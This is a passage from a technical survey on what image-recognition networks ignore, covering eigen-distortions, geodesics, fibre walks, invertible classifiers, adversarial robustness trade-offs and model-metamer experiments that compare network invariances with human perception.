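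For a 224 × 224-pixel colour image, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, but the method only needs its product with one image at a time. It starts with random noise, multiplies by JᵀJ, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest and eventually dominates. In the three-pixel network, without the rescaling, (1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1), then (2, 2, 1), then (4, 4, 1), and approaches the direction (1, 1, 0).

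Repeating the process with JᵀJ − λ_max I, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue and I the identity matrix, gives the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the smallest eigenvalue. If a layer ignores many directions equally, the result is a mixture of them that depends on the starting noise, so the picture is one example of what the layer ignores.

Berardino and colleagues made these distortions from six photographs for six layers of VGG16. Ten people saw each photograph with and without a distortion, for one second each, and chose the more distorted version. The distortions from early layers matched human vision better than those from deeper layers. The changes that should have been hardest to see were generally easier for people to see when they came from deeper layers. Deep layers therefore barely respond to some changes that people can see, either because training made them insensitive to those changes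 or because the architecture discards them.

The test also distinguished between models that had seemed about equally good. One was a generic convolutional network with 436,908 parameters. Another had only 12 parameters and imitated the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex. After both were trained on people's ratings of distorted images, their predictions for new images correlated with human ratings at 0.86 and 0.82, respectively. But when 19 people viewed the eigen-distortions, the 12-parameter model predicted their sensitivity much better. The rated images contained only certain kinds of distortion, whereas the eigen-distortions are the changes for which each model makes its most extreme predictions.

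### Distortions that separate networks

Two networks can have similar extreme eigenvectors and still differ in other directions. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, look directly for changes on which networks disagree. Let d(u) = √(uᵀJᵀJu) be a network's sensitivity to a distortion u. For a pair of distortions, u and v, they calculate

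log(d(u)/d(v))

for every network, and choose the pair that makes this number vary most between networks. If one network has sensitivities of 4 and 1 to the pair and another has 1 and 4, their values are 1.39 and −1.39. Multiplying all of a network's activations by ten changes nothing, because the factor cancels.

This method produces two distortions per photograph, however many networks it compares. Eigen-distortions require two for each network, which quickly becomes too many to test on people.

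Feather and colleagues compared several layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to distortions in textured or high-contrast areas, while ResNet-50 was more sensitive to distortions in smooth areas. The difference also appeared in newly trained copies of both networks, and training on stylised images did not remove it.

Adversarial training had a larger effect. When the comparison included adversarially trained versions, the networks' distortions grouped by training method instead of architecture. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges. These are relative sensitivities, so the standard networks may still respond to smooth colour changes.

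### The shortest path between two images

Eigenvectors describe changes around one image, whereas *Geodesics of learned representations* (Hénaff and Simoncelli, 2015) examines the path between two, such as a photograph and a copy shifted by 8 pixels. The method searches for a sequence of images whose representations follow the shortest route between the two, called a geodesic. If shifting the photograph moves its representation along a straight line, the intermediate images should be partly shifted photographs. For raw pixels, the shortest route is a cross-fade, whose middle frame shows two faint copies of the scene.

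The method minimises the sum of squared steps,

E = Σ ‖Φ(xₙ) − Φ(xₙ₋₁)‖².

Squaring encourages even spacing, because the squares of steps of 1 and 3 sum to 10, while those of two steps of 2 sum to 8. The search starts from a cross-fade with ten steps and adjusts all the intermediate images to reduce E. Since Φ discards information, many sequences can be equally short in the representation, and the method selects the one that is also shortest in pixels. To find it, the method repeatedly shortens the pixel path, leaving out any part of the change that would affect E to first order, and then minimises E again.

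Hénaff and Simoncelli tested the third pooling stage of a 16-layer VGG network with 8-pixel shifts, 4-degree rotations and 10% enlargements. All three produced double images instead of smooth movement. Hénaff and Simoncelli suspected max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block and can produce false patterns when it reduces the resolution. They replaced it with a smoother operation that squares the activations, blurs them and takes the square root. The paths then followed the real transformations closely, even though the other weights were unchanged. They suggested that retraining the network with this pooling could improve recognition, but did not test this.

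Geodesics can reveal too little invariance as well as too much, whereas model metamers reveal only too much. If a representation copies the pixels, every metamer is identical to the original and looks perfect, even though the representation has no invariance. Its geodesic is a cross-fade, which shows the problem. However, a smooth geodesic doesn't prove that the network ignores a shift, because a representation that records position along a straight line would also produce one.

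### Walking along a fibre

Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, start from one image and repeatedly step in directions that the network ignores. Unlike a geodesic, the resulting path doesn't need a second image as its endpoint. At each step, their algorithm calculates JᵀJ, finds the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, and moves a short distance along a random combination of them. If the steps were infinitely small, the network's output would never change.

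Benfenati and Marta count 784 − 10 = 774 ignored directions for a network that takes 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and has ten outputs. Stepping both ways along every direction would produce too many images to handle within a few rounds, so they take a single random path.

Even a single path slowly leaves the fibre. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) sets the step length to 1/√λ_max. For the network that multiplies two pixels, two such steps move the input from (2, 1, 5) to (2.4, 0.8, 5) and then to about (2.78, 0.68, 5), and the product falls from 2 to 1.92 and then to about 1.87. Smaller steps reduce the error but take longer. The computation per step grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so doubling an image's width and height multiplies it by 64.

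A walk can also miss parts of the fibre. If pixels could be negative, (−2, −1, 5) would have the same representation as (2, 1, 5), but every path between them changes the product along the way. With ReLU, the number of ignored directions can vary. If a unit outputs ReLU(3x₁), a positive output determines x₁, but an output of 0 is consistent with every image where x₁ ≤ 0. Benfenati and Marta's theory does not cover max pooling, so they use average pooling.

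Benfenati and colleagues apply the walk to transformers, where it changes the vectors that represent image patches or words. The user chooses which patches may change. The method then turns the new vectors back into pixels and moves the result to the nearest allowed values, which can take the image off the fibre. In the original three-pixel network, for example, (4, −1, 5) lies on the fibre of (3, 5), but raising the negative brightness to zero gives (4, 0, 5), whose representation is (4, 5). The final image therefore needs to be re-encoded to check whether its representation has changed.

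They also use the largest eigenvalue for each patch to map sensitivity. In a vision transformer trained on digits, bright areas mark the 2 × 2-pixel patches where a small change would affect the prediction most. The map is easier to interpret than the walk, since most of the 774 directions probably have nothing to do with how people write digits and would add noise. The image generator in the search by Tausani and colleagues avoids such noise.

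### Exact inversion of a classifier

Jacobsen and colleagues avoid approximation by building a classifier that is itself invertible, whereas Rombach and colleagues fitted an invertible network to an existing one. Jacobsen's classifier turns an image into as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Some of them, z_s, are the scores that decide the class, one per class. The classifier doesn't use the rest, z_n.

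To see what the scores leave out, Jacobsen and colleagues take z_s from image A and z_n from image B, and run the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B)).

The result has exactly the same scores as A. An invertible version of the three-pixel network could output (x₁ + x₂, x₃) as z_s and x₁ − x₂ as z_n. If A is (2, 1, 5) and B is (7, 2, 4), the combination has A's sum of 3, A's third pixel of 5 and B's difference of 5, which gives (4, −1, 5). This image lies on A's fibre but isn't natural, because a difference of 5 never occurs with a sum of 3 in natural images. In general, the method produces natural images only if z_s and z_n are independent.

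On ImageNet, the combined images looked like B, with occasional coloured artefacts. Images of completely different objects could therefore have identical scores for all 1,000 classes. The classifier's top-1 error was 29.5%, between VGG19's 28.7% and ResNet-18's 30.4%, so the result doesn't come from an unusually poor network. An ordinary ResNet-152 can't run backwards, but adjusting images until their scores roughly matched a target gave similar results.

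Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that excessive invariance is a second cause of adversarial vulnerability, alongside excessive sensitivity. They acknowledge that one image can illustrate both. The network looks too invariant when x* is compared with A, which shows a different object but gets the same scores, and too sensitive when x* is compared with B, which shows the same object but gets different scores. The images show that the scores don't match human judgement, but which failure they illustrate depends on the image used for comparison.

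### Why training allows it, and a proposed remedy

A classifier can be accurate and still be excessively invariant. For example, suppose a classifier must separate points on two spheres in 100 dimensions that share a centre and have radii of 1 and 10. If it measures each point's distance from the centre but leaves out one coordinate, it can still separate random points perfectly, because a single coordinate usually contributes little to the distance. But changing only that coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer.

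The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is low when the scores predict the label. Once a few features predict it well enough, using the others lowers the loss very little, so class information can remain in z_n. On handwritten digits, a separate classifier given only z_n had an error of 0.34%, slightly below the main classifier's 0.39%.

Jacobsen and colleagues therefore train a second classifier to predict the label from z_n, while training the main network to make that classifier fail. Another term in the loss encourages z_s and z_n to be independent. After training, exchanging z_n changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, while the main classifier's stayed at 0.38%. But random guessing would give an error of about 90%, so z_n still contained a lot of information about the class.

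They also tested the remedy by adding misleading hints to the training digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel gave away the class, and the test images lacked that pixel. In the other, each class had its own background texture, and they shuffled the textures for the test. All the networks made almost no errors while the hints were reliable. The table shows their errors once the hints were removed or shuffled.

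| Network | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary training | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, with the remedy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two invertible networks, because they differ only in training. The remedy clearly helps, but a 60% error on digits is still very high. The remedy also requires access to z_n, which an ordinary classifier doesn't provide.

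### Robustness can make invariance worse

Reducing a network's sensitivity doesn't necessarily reduce its invariance. For a linear classifier, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) relates robustness to small changes to the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any direction. Invariance depends on the matrix's smallest singular value and its null space. Halving every weight in the three-pixel network would halve its sensitivity, but the network would still ignore (1, −1, 0).

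In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue that training for robustness can make a network more invariant to changes that matter. Such training teaches the network to give the same answer for every image within some distance of a training image. If that distance is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, the network learns to classify the 5 as a 3. Smaller distances don't solve the problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. Replacing an object can change the pixels by the same amount as adding noise that nobody notices.

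To test this, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 handwritten digits. For each one, they found the closest training image of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and copied parts of the difference into the digit. Forty people labelled the results. In one version of the test, at least 70% of the people who labelled an image agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images, and successful changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels. For the images that people had relabelled, an ordinary ResNet-18 gave the same label as people 80% of the time, while five networks designed for robustness did so only 27% to 58% of the time.

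Even a network with a mathematical guarantee had this problem. It was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the brightness range. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network's labels matched people's on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that such changes never alter the digit. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data made robust networks match people's labels more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

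These results concern the network's final answer, while Jacobsen and colleagues studied the scores that determine it. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that adversarial training has the opposite effect on those scores, making it harder to find images of different objects that produce the same scores. The metamer experiments in a later section test this for internal layers.

### Directions that a loss or a task leaves free

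Ordinary classifiers can also compute information that has no effect on their answers. The last layer multiplies the features h by a matrix W, so any part of h in the null space of W disappears. The projector

P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W

extracts the part that W uses, where ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that exists for every matrix. The rest is h − Ph. If W adds two features with the values (3, 5), the part it uses is (4, 4) and the rest is (−1, 1), which contributes nothing to the total of 8.

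The training loss doesn't act on the unused part directly, but that part still changes as the earlier layers learn. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) asked whether it comes to contain anything useful. They chose 256 random directions, kept them fixed throughout training, and measured how well the features along them predicted which examples would be difficult for the finished network. They did this both for all the features and for the unused part alone.

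The features became slightly more informative about difficulty when networks learned to estimate surface orientation or fill in missing parts of images, but not when they learned to classify. For surface orientation, a single direction through all the features explained 2.8% of the variation in difficulty before training and 6.4% afterwards. In the unused part of the features, a linear measure of the relationship with difficulty hardly changed (0.017 before and 0.016 after), while a nonlinear one rose from 0.009 to 0.015. A probe trained to find this information might recover more.

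A task can also depend only slightly on some directions. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) looked for directions in which CLIP's final representations hardly vary across large collections of images and captions. In one version of CLIP, they found 164 such directions out of 768. Removing them reduced top-five accuracy on ImageNet only from 91.2% to 91.1%, while removing 164 random directions reduced it to 89.3%. In the largest SigLIP2 model they tested, removing 405 of 1,024 directions reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

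The encoder responds along these directions, even though they are called noise. Most of the images with the largest components along them were placeholders that websites show when a picture is unavailable. That information doesn't help with ImageNet classification, but it might help with cleaning up image collections.

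## Testing whether people and other networks share the invariances

A recogniser has to ignore some changes to an image, so ignoring a change is a fault only if the change matters. For most vision tasks, the obvious standard is whether it matters to people. In colour science, two lights with different spectra are metamers if people see them as the same colour. Similarly, a model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces the same activations at a chosen layer of a network.

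Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made metamers of photographs and speech clips and tested whether people could recognise them. People recognised the metamers made from early layers but not those made from deep ones. Feather and colleagues (2023) extended the test to many more networks and added controls.

If a network is invariant only to changes that people also ignore when they recognise a dog, any image with the same late-layer representation as a dog photograph should look like a dog to people. If people can't tell what such an image shows, the network has discarded information they rely on. Passing this test doesn't show that the network shares people's invariances, since a network that merely copied the pixels would also pass.

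In their 2023 study, Feather and colleagues asked people only to name the object in each metamer. They chose this over the stricter test of whether people would mistake the metamer for the original, because people can compare two dog photographs by fur, lighting or anything else they notice, while most of the networks had learned a single task. A metamer that people can't recognise would fail the stricter test too.

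### Making and checking the metamers

The search starts from white noise and changes the pixels to minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖ / ‖Φ(x₀)‖,

where x₀ is the original photograph. It runs for 24,000 steps, halving the largest allowed step every 3,000, and uses no image prior. Layers that end in a ReLU need one adjustment. The derivative of a ReLU is zero for every negative input, so the search can't find out how to switch a silent unit on. At the matched layer, Feather and colleagues therefore replaced this derivative with 1.

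They kept a metamer only if it met two criteria. First, its activations had to match the original's far more closely than activations matched within a million randomly chosen pairs of natural images or sounds. It had to pass this test on two kinds of correlation and on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 20 decibels when the squared error is 1% of the total squared activation. Second, the network had to give the metamer the same label as the original. Self-supervised networks don't assign labels, so the team trained a linear classifier on top of each one.

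The image test used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as dogs, boats and ovens. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, then a patch of noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people identified about 89% of ordinary photographs. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering its original.

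For the sound test, participants heard a two-second speech clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. They were right about 86% of the time for ordinary speech, whereas guessing would be right about 0.13% of the time.

### Recognition falls to near chance

Twenty-two people saw metamers from five standard classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. Another 21 saw metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets, including two versions of CLIP and a large vision transformer. For all ten networks, people recognised fewer metamers from deeper stages and were near chance at the last stages. Many of the metamers from late stages looked like noise. The networks still classified the metamers about as well as the photographs. Recognition also fell sharply with depth for 20 people who listened to metamers from two speech networks, and Feather and colleagues describe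 those from late stages as sounding like noise.

An image can carry information about its category even when people classify it inaccurately. If everyone took the cat metamers for dogs, accuracy on them would be zero, but the images would still contain information that separates cats from boats. Feather and colleagues checked for consistent mistakes like this by splitting the participants into two halves and comparing their errors. At the late stages, the halves agreed no more than expected by chance.

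Poor matching doesn't explain the result either, because at the networks' final stage the average rank correlation between activations for the metamer and the original exceeded 0.99 in 209 of the 219 cases. In a smaller laboratory test with ten people, a different optimisation method changed how the metamers looked but not how well people recognised them.

### Which kinds of training help

Four self-supervised networks gave similar results with groups of 21 and 23 people. This suggests that the cause was not simply learning from labels, which requires a network to keep only the category. Some of the four had more recognisable metamers at middle stages, but recognition still approached chance at the final stages.

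Training networks on stylised images, which is meant to reduce their reliance on texture, did not detectably change how well 21 participants recognised the networks' metamers. The networks' preference for texture therefore can't be the main reason that people fail to recognise them.

Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and AlexNet, with 20 people for each architecture, and all five had more recognisable metamers than the standard networks. Random changes of the same size during training didn't have this effect, so the benefit must depend on choosing changes that mislead the network. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs, even though people had only 16 options, which made guessing easier. A blurred shape against blue, for instance, leaves only a few plausible answers.

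This is compatible with the finding by Tramèr and colleagues that robust networks kept the same prediction when small edits turned one digit into another, because a search that starts from noise is unlikely to find such an edit. Adversarial training can stop a network from responding to noise as it does to a dog, while also making it insensitive to the few pixels that separate a 3 from a 5.

More robust networks also don't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the one that reduced aliasing (false patterns that appear when a network samples a signal too coarsely) had much more recognisable metamers.

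For example, a layer that keeps every second value turns the fine stripes 1, 0, 1, 0 into 1, 1, which is also its output for a plain bright patch. Its metamers can therefore contain fine stripes that the original lacks. Averaging neighbouring values first gives 0.5, 0.5 for the stripes and 1, 1 for the patch, so the layer can distinguish them. This change helped mainly at AlexNet's middle stages. In the 2019 study, reducing aliasing also helped speech networks, though not at their deepest layers.

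Networks that predict brain activity well don't necessarily produce metamers that people can recognise. When the experiments took place, three of the five standard classifiers ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting responses in the monkey visual cortex. Across 26 networks, benchmark scores for four visual areas did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the metamers.

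### Invariances peculiar to each network

Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to all the others to test whether networks share invariances that people lack, perhaps because they learn from similar photographs. When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks mostly couldn't either. For example, other networks generally failed on metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, as people did. Recognition by people and by other networks had a rank correlation of at least 0.86 across the stages of the image networks, and also across those of the speech networks.

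Depth alone would produce some of this correlation, because both people and other networks recognise fewer of the metamers made from a network's later layers. A fairer comparison keeps the architecture the same and changes the training. Both people and other networks found metamers from adversarially trained ResNet-50s easier to recognise than those from a standard ResNet-50. This supports the view that many of the invariances people don't share are specific to one network, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

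Individual people could have peculiar invariances too. Nobody can make metamers for an individual brain, because the search needs access to all of that brain's responses. If those metamers also looked like noise to everyone else, the gap between people and networks would be less remarkable. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduced the networks' peculiar invariances, so they aren't an unavoidable feature of recognition.

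The brain may also recognise objects by representing their identity and pose along separate directions, without merging any inputs. One part of the brain could then read off the identity while the pose remains available to others. A network trained on several tasks at once might do the same.

### Whether noise is a fair test

A natural objection is that these images are unlike anything people or networks normally see, so a network could treat photographs much as people do and still behave strangely on noise. The search also tends to produce noisy images, because it changes only what affects the chosen layer and leaves any starting noise that the network ignores.

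Feather and colleagues tested whether a preference for smooth images would solve the problem. They made metamers from a standard AlexNet with Mahendran and Vedaldi's regularisers, at strengths chosen to make the images as recognisable as possible. Twenty people recognised these metamers better than the unregularised ones, but less well than unregularised metamers from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

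The regularisers also made matching harder. At the strongest setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first stage met the matching criteria, and even the successful ones tended to match less closely, so some of the gain may have come from moving off the fibre.

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that such choices explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether late layers have human-like invariances. They compared three searches:

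- one with no regulariser
- one that prefers smooth images whose match survives small transformations
- one that rewards images for looking different from the original

The third search uses the perceptual measure LPIPS in place of a human judge.

For a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the unregularised search returned images that looked like the starting noise. With the smoothness preference, some of the original's colour patterns appeared. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, both searches returned images that resembled the original. Even for this network, the third search found images that looked nothing like the original.

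People also judged the unregularised images in two tests. In one, they chose whether each image looked more like the original photograph or the starting noise. In the other, they matched each image to one of three photographs, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the results for networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Training | Chose the original over the noise | Matched to the right photograph |
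|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 5.3% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| VGG16 | Standard | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| VGG16 | Adversarial | 95.5% | 91.8% |

The robust networks do better here than in the study by Feather and colleagues, probably because matching an image to a visible photograph is easier than naming it after a brief glimpse. Adversarial training doesn't always work this well. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, people chose the original over the noise for a robust VGG16 only 38.8% of the time.

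Nanda and colleagues also used LPIPS instead of human judges in larger comparisons. LPIPS separates standard from robust networks, but it scored the robust ResNet-50 at 53.6% on the first test, where people scored it at 99.5%. Its scores are therefore more useful for broad comparisons than for estimating what people would see.

The original photograph is always on its own fibre, so every fibre contains at least one recognisable image. A search with a strong enough preference for natural images could find a recognisable image for almost any network. That would show that the prior and the representation together can recover the object, but not that people and the network share the same invariances. If a search for different-looking images finds an unrecognisable one, the agreement is incomplete, but such images may still be rare.

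An unregularised search finds the images that gradient descent reaches from noise. These aren't a uniform sample of the fibre, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge, but the search uses the same kind of starting point for every network and works without a prior. That makes it the best of the three for comparing networks, and Nanda and colleagues recommend it for this purpose. It's reasonable to give noise-like metamers less weight when studying only how a network treats ordinary photographs, but not when proposing the network as a model of human vision, because such a model should also account for people seeing noise as noise.

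### Measuring shared invariance between networks

Recognition tests show only whether a metamer keeps its category. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, compare representations directly with a measure called STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations). For a batch of photographs X, they use a reference network A to make a batch of metamers X′. They then measure how similar the two batches are to a target network B:

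STIR(B | A) = average of S(B(X), B(X′)).

The average is over repeated batches, and S is a similarity score called linear CKA. It equals 1 when the two sets of representations are identical or when one is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. STIR can therefore be 1 even if B's representations change in these ways.

The order in which two networks are compared matters, because one can share all of the other's invariances without the reverse being true. Let A be the three-pixel network, with outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₃, and let B output the sum of all three pixels. B's output is the sum of A's two outputs, so B shares all of A's invariances. For example, B gives 8 for every image that A maps to (3, 5). But B also gives 8 for (8, 0, 0), which A maps to (8, 0), so A doesn't share all of B's invariances.

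The table shows results for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The fourth column gives the usual CKA comparison of two networks on the same photographs, and the last column shows how often the two networks gave the metamers the same label. Where the networks had the same kind of training, the table gives results for both directions.

| Reference network | Target network | STIR | CKA on photographs | Same label |
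|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Another standard | 0.605, 0.562 | 0.967 | 52.1%, 34.7% |
| Robust | Another robust | 0.934, 0.939 | 0.937 | 89.1%, 90.1% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.509 | 0.536 | 55.5% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.405 | 0.536 | 14.0% |

The two standard networks differ only in their random starting weights and represent photographs almost identically, but each responds quite differently to the other's metamers. This fits the evidence that individual networks have their own particular invariances, and it shows that comparing networks on photographs alone can miss them.

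Nanda and colleagues also searched for images that keep A's representation the same while changing B's as much as possible. STIR then fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the two robust networks. Two networks can therefore have closely matching invariances on the metamers that an ordinary search finds but differ on other metamers in the same fibre.

### Matching several networks at once

If the inhuman invariances are mostly specific to one network, an image that matches several networks should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by adjusting an image for ten steps on each network in rotation. They matched layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network, and measured recognisability by whether classifiers gave the metamer the same label as the original.

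At the deepest of these layers, a group of four ordinary convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers, while a single VGG-19 didn't. Metamers from three robust convolutional networks were also recognisable and looked more natural. Four ordinary transformers produced images that were neither natural nor recognisable. Four robust transformers produced natural-looking images that scored low on recognisability, so a metamer can look realistic without keeping the right content.

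The improvement doesn't prove that the networks share human-like invariances. Each extra network adds constraints, which can force the image closer to the original. Suppose a second three-pixel network outputs x₁ and x₂ + x₃, so that it maps (2, 1, 5) to (2, 6). Each network alone allows a line of metamers, but the only image that matches both is (2, 1, 5). People would recognise that image even though the two networks share no invariance. A recognisable metamer is therefore more informative if it also differs clearly from the original.

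### Comparing 15 families of networks

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, studied the direction of sharing on a much larger scale. They used the features of each of 80 image classifiers, from 15 families, to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Modelling two visual areas per person gave 1,280 models. They then made 9,000 metamers, each matching the responses that all the models in one family predicted for one person and one area.

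The transfer score measures how well a metamer transfers to another family. It is the change in predicted response between the original and the metamer, divided by the typical difference between two photographs and multiplied by −1. A score of 0 means no change, and −1 means a change as large as that between two different photographs. The average was −0.087 within a family and −0.413 between families.

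They split each score between different families into four parts:

T(F → G) = μ + r_F + c_G + R_FG.

Here μ is the overall average, r_F measures how well family F's metamers transfer in general, c_G measures how well family G preserves its responses to other families' metamers, and R_FG is the effect specific to the pair. For new photographs, the two family effects reduced the error in predicting scores by about 30% compared with using the average alone. Adding the pair-specific effect reduced the remaining error by 6.4%. Most of the predictable differences therefore come from each family's general tendencies rather than from specific pairings.

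In the results for one person and one visual area, VGG's metamers transferred well, but VGG responded differently to other families' metamers. MobileNet showed the opposite pattern. From the family effects alone, we would expect VGG's metamers to score about 0.35 higher when tested on MobileNet than MobileNet's metamers would when tested on VGG.

Some of this asymmetry may come from the method. The VGG family contains eight networks and the MobileNet family three, so VGG's metamers had to satisfy more constraints. Most of the pattern also seems to come from the image classifiers rather than the brain data, because distances between the classifiers' own features gave transfer patterns even more consistent across people. Ono and colleagues compared predicted brain responses, so their scores don't show whether the metamers would look alike to a person or produce similar activity in a real brain.

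### Metamers of graphs

In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to graph neural networks, which update each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. In Cora, a common test dataset, each node is a scientific paper, its features record which words the paper contains, and its links are citations. Xu and colleagues started with random features or random links and adjusted them until the activations at a chosen layer matched those of the original graph.

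Their theory gives d − r ignored directions for one node, where d is the number of entries in the node's combined neighbour features and r is the rank of the Jacobian of the calculation that follows. This count omits changes to the neighbours that leave their combined features the same. For example, two neighbours with the values 2 and 4 have the same average as two with the value 3, so any later calculation on that average gives the same result for both pairs.

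They found extreme invariance in several standard architectures, which changes to architecture and training only partly reduced. Their consistency score for node features is

C = s·m + (1 − s)(1 − m),

where s is the similarity between the new and original features and m is the share of nodes that keep their predicted label. If s is 0.1 and m is 0.95, C is 0.14. The low score reflects that the labels hardly changed although the features changed a great deal.

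A close match at one layer should also keep the later layers and the labels nearly the same. When m is 1, C equals s, so the score measures only how different the features are. Different features aren't necessarily a fault, since two papers on one topic can use different words. People can judge whether a metamer still looks like a dog, but there is no equally obvious way to judge a table of word counts.

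### Scenes that people accept as the original

Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, reverse the test by looking for images that people treat as the same. 45 people each completed 300 trials while a camera tracked their eyes. In each trial, a photograph disappeared after the person had looked at 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 places in it. During a five-second pause, a version of Stable Diffusion generated a new scene from sharp DINOv2 features of those places and features from a blurred copy of the whole photograph. The person then saw either the original or the new scene for 0.2 seconds and judged whether it was the same as before.

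People accepted many of the generated scenes as the original. A separate group of 12 people judged scenes whose sharp features came from randomly chosen places, and found even some of these convincing. When the features came from the places a person had looked at, similarity in high-level content, such as the objects and setting, best predicted whether that person would accept the scene.

These scenes are metamers in a looser sense than matching colours are. After a pause and a brief second look, someone may miss a change that would be obvious with the pictures side by side. The accepted scenes therefore depend on people's memory as well as their perception. They also come from a generator that favours plausible photographs, so they show which natural variations people overlook, but not every difference people would miss.

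Generated scenes that people accept as the original could reveal a disagreement that model metamers can't. If a network represented such a scene very differently from the original, it would be responding to something people missed. The test would be biased towards DINOv2, because the generator builds each scene from DINOv2's features.

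## How far the pictures can be trusted

A picture made from a representation can mislead in four ways. The image prior can add details that the representation doesn't contain. The method can miss part of the fibre, which makes the network look more sensitive than it is. The network may process the picture differently from how it processes a photograph. What one layer ignores can differ from what the whole model ignores. A picture can be free of one fault and still have another, so no single check is enough.

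### Details supplied by the prior

Researchers who reconstruct medical scans face a sharper version of the first problem, because a doctor may act on an invented detail. A scanner turns an image x into measurements

y = f(x) + e,

where f describes the scanner and e is noise smaller than some limit ε. Many images can fit the same y, and a decoder has to choose between them. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, define when that choice is a hallucination. Let x be the true image and d a detail that it lacks, such as a cyst. The decoder hallucinates d if x + d is a realistic image and the decoder, given measurements of x, returns pictures within a distance η of x + d and at least η from x.

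The theory requires f to be continuous, as most networks are, so it should still apply if we replace the scanner with a network and y with z. The realistic images that fit y then become the natural fibre, with a tolerance of ε. The experiments used scans, satellite images and digits, not representations.

Let D be the greatest distance between two images on that natural fibre. Suppose a decoder returns only realistic images that pass the re-encoding check, and its pictures for one y all lie within η of each other, where η is less than D/2. Iagaru and colleagues prove that the decoder must then hallucinate a detail for at least one image that fits y. This is because any picture it returns is at least D/2 from one of the two most distant images on the fibre.

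In the three-pixel network, the natural images for z = (3, 5) run from (1.5, 1.5, 5) to (3, 0, 5), so D is about 2.12. A decoder that always returns one picture is therefore wrong by at least 1.06 for some original. If it returns (3, 0, 5) when the original was (1.5, 1.5, 5), the dark second pixel is a hallucination, even though the picture looks natural and re-encodes to exactly (3, 5). Training the decoder better can't remove this limit, because it depends only on the network and the natural images.

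An experiment with handwritten digits separated the effect of the prior from the effect of ambiguity. Iagaru and colleagues shrank the digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12 and trained three decoders to restore them, one without added noise and two with different amounts. The training data contained no 1s, 3s or 4s. The decoder without noise restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the 1s, 3s and 4s. The other two turned some digits into different ones, and did so more often when the noise was stronger. One 4 became a 9. When the team shrank that 9, added fresh noise 50 times and decoded the results, they got a 9 every time, so the wrong answer was stable. All three decoders had the same gap in their training data, but it caused errors only when noise made the input ambiguous.

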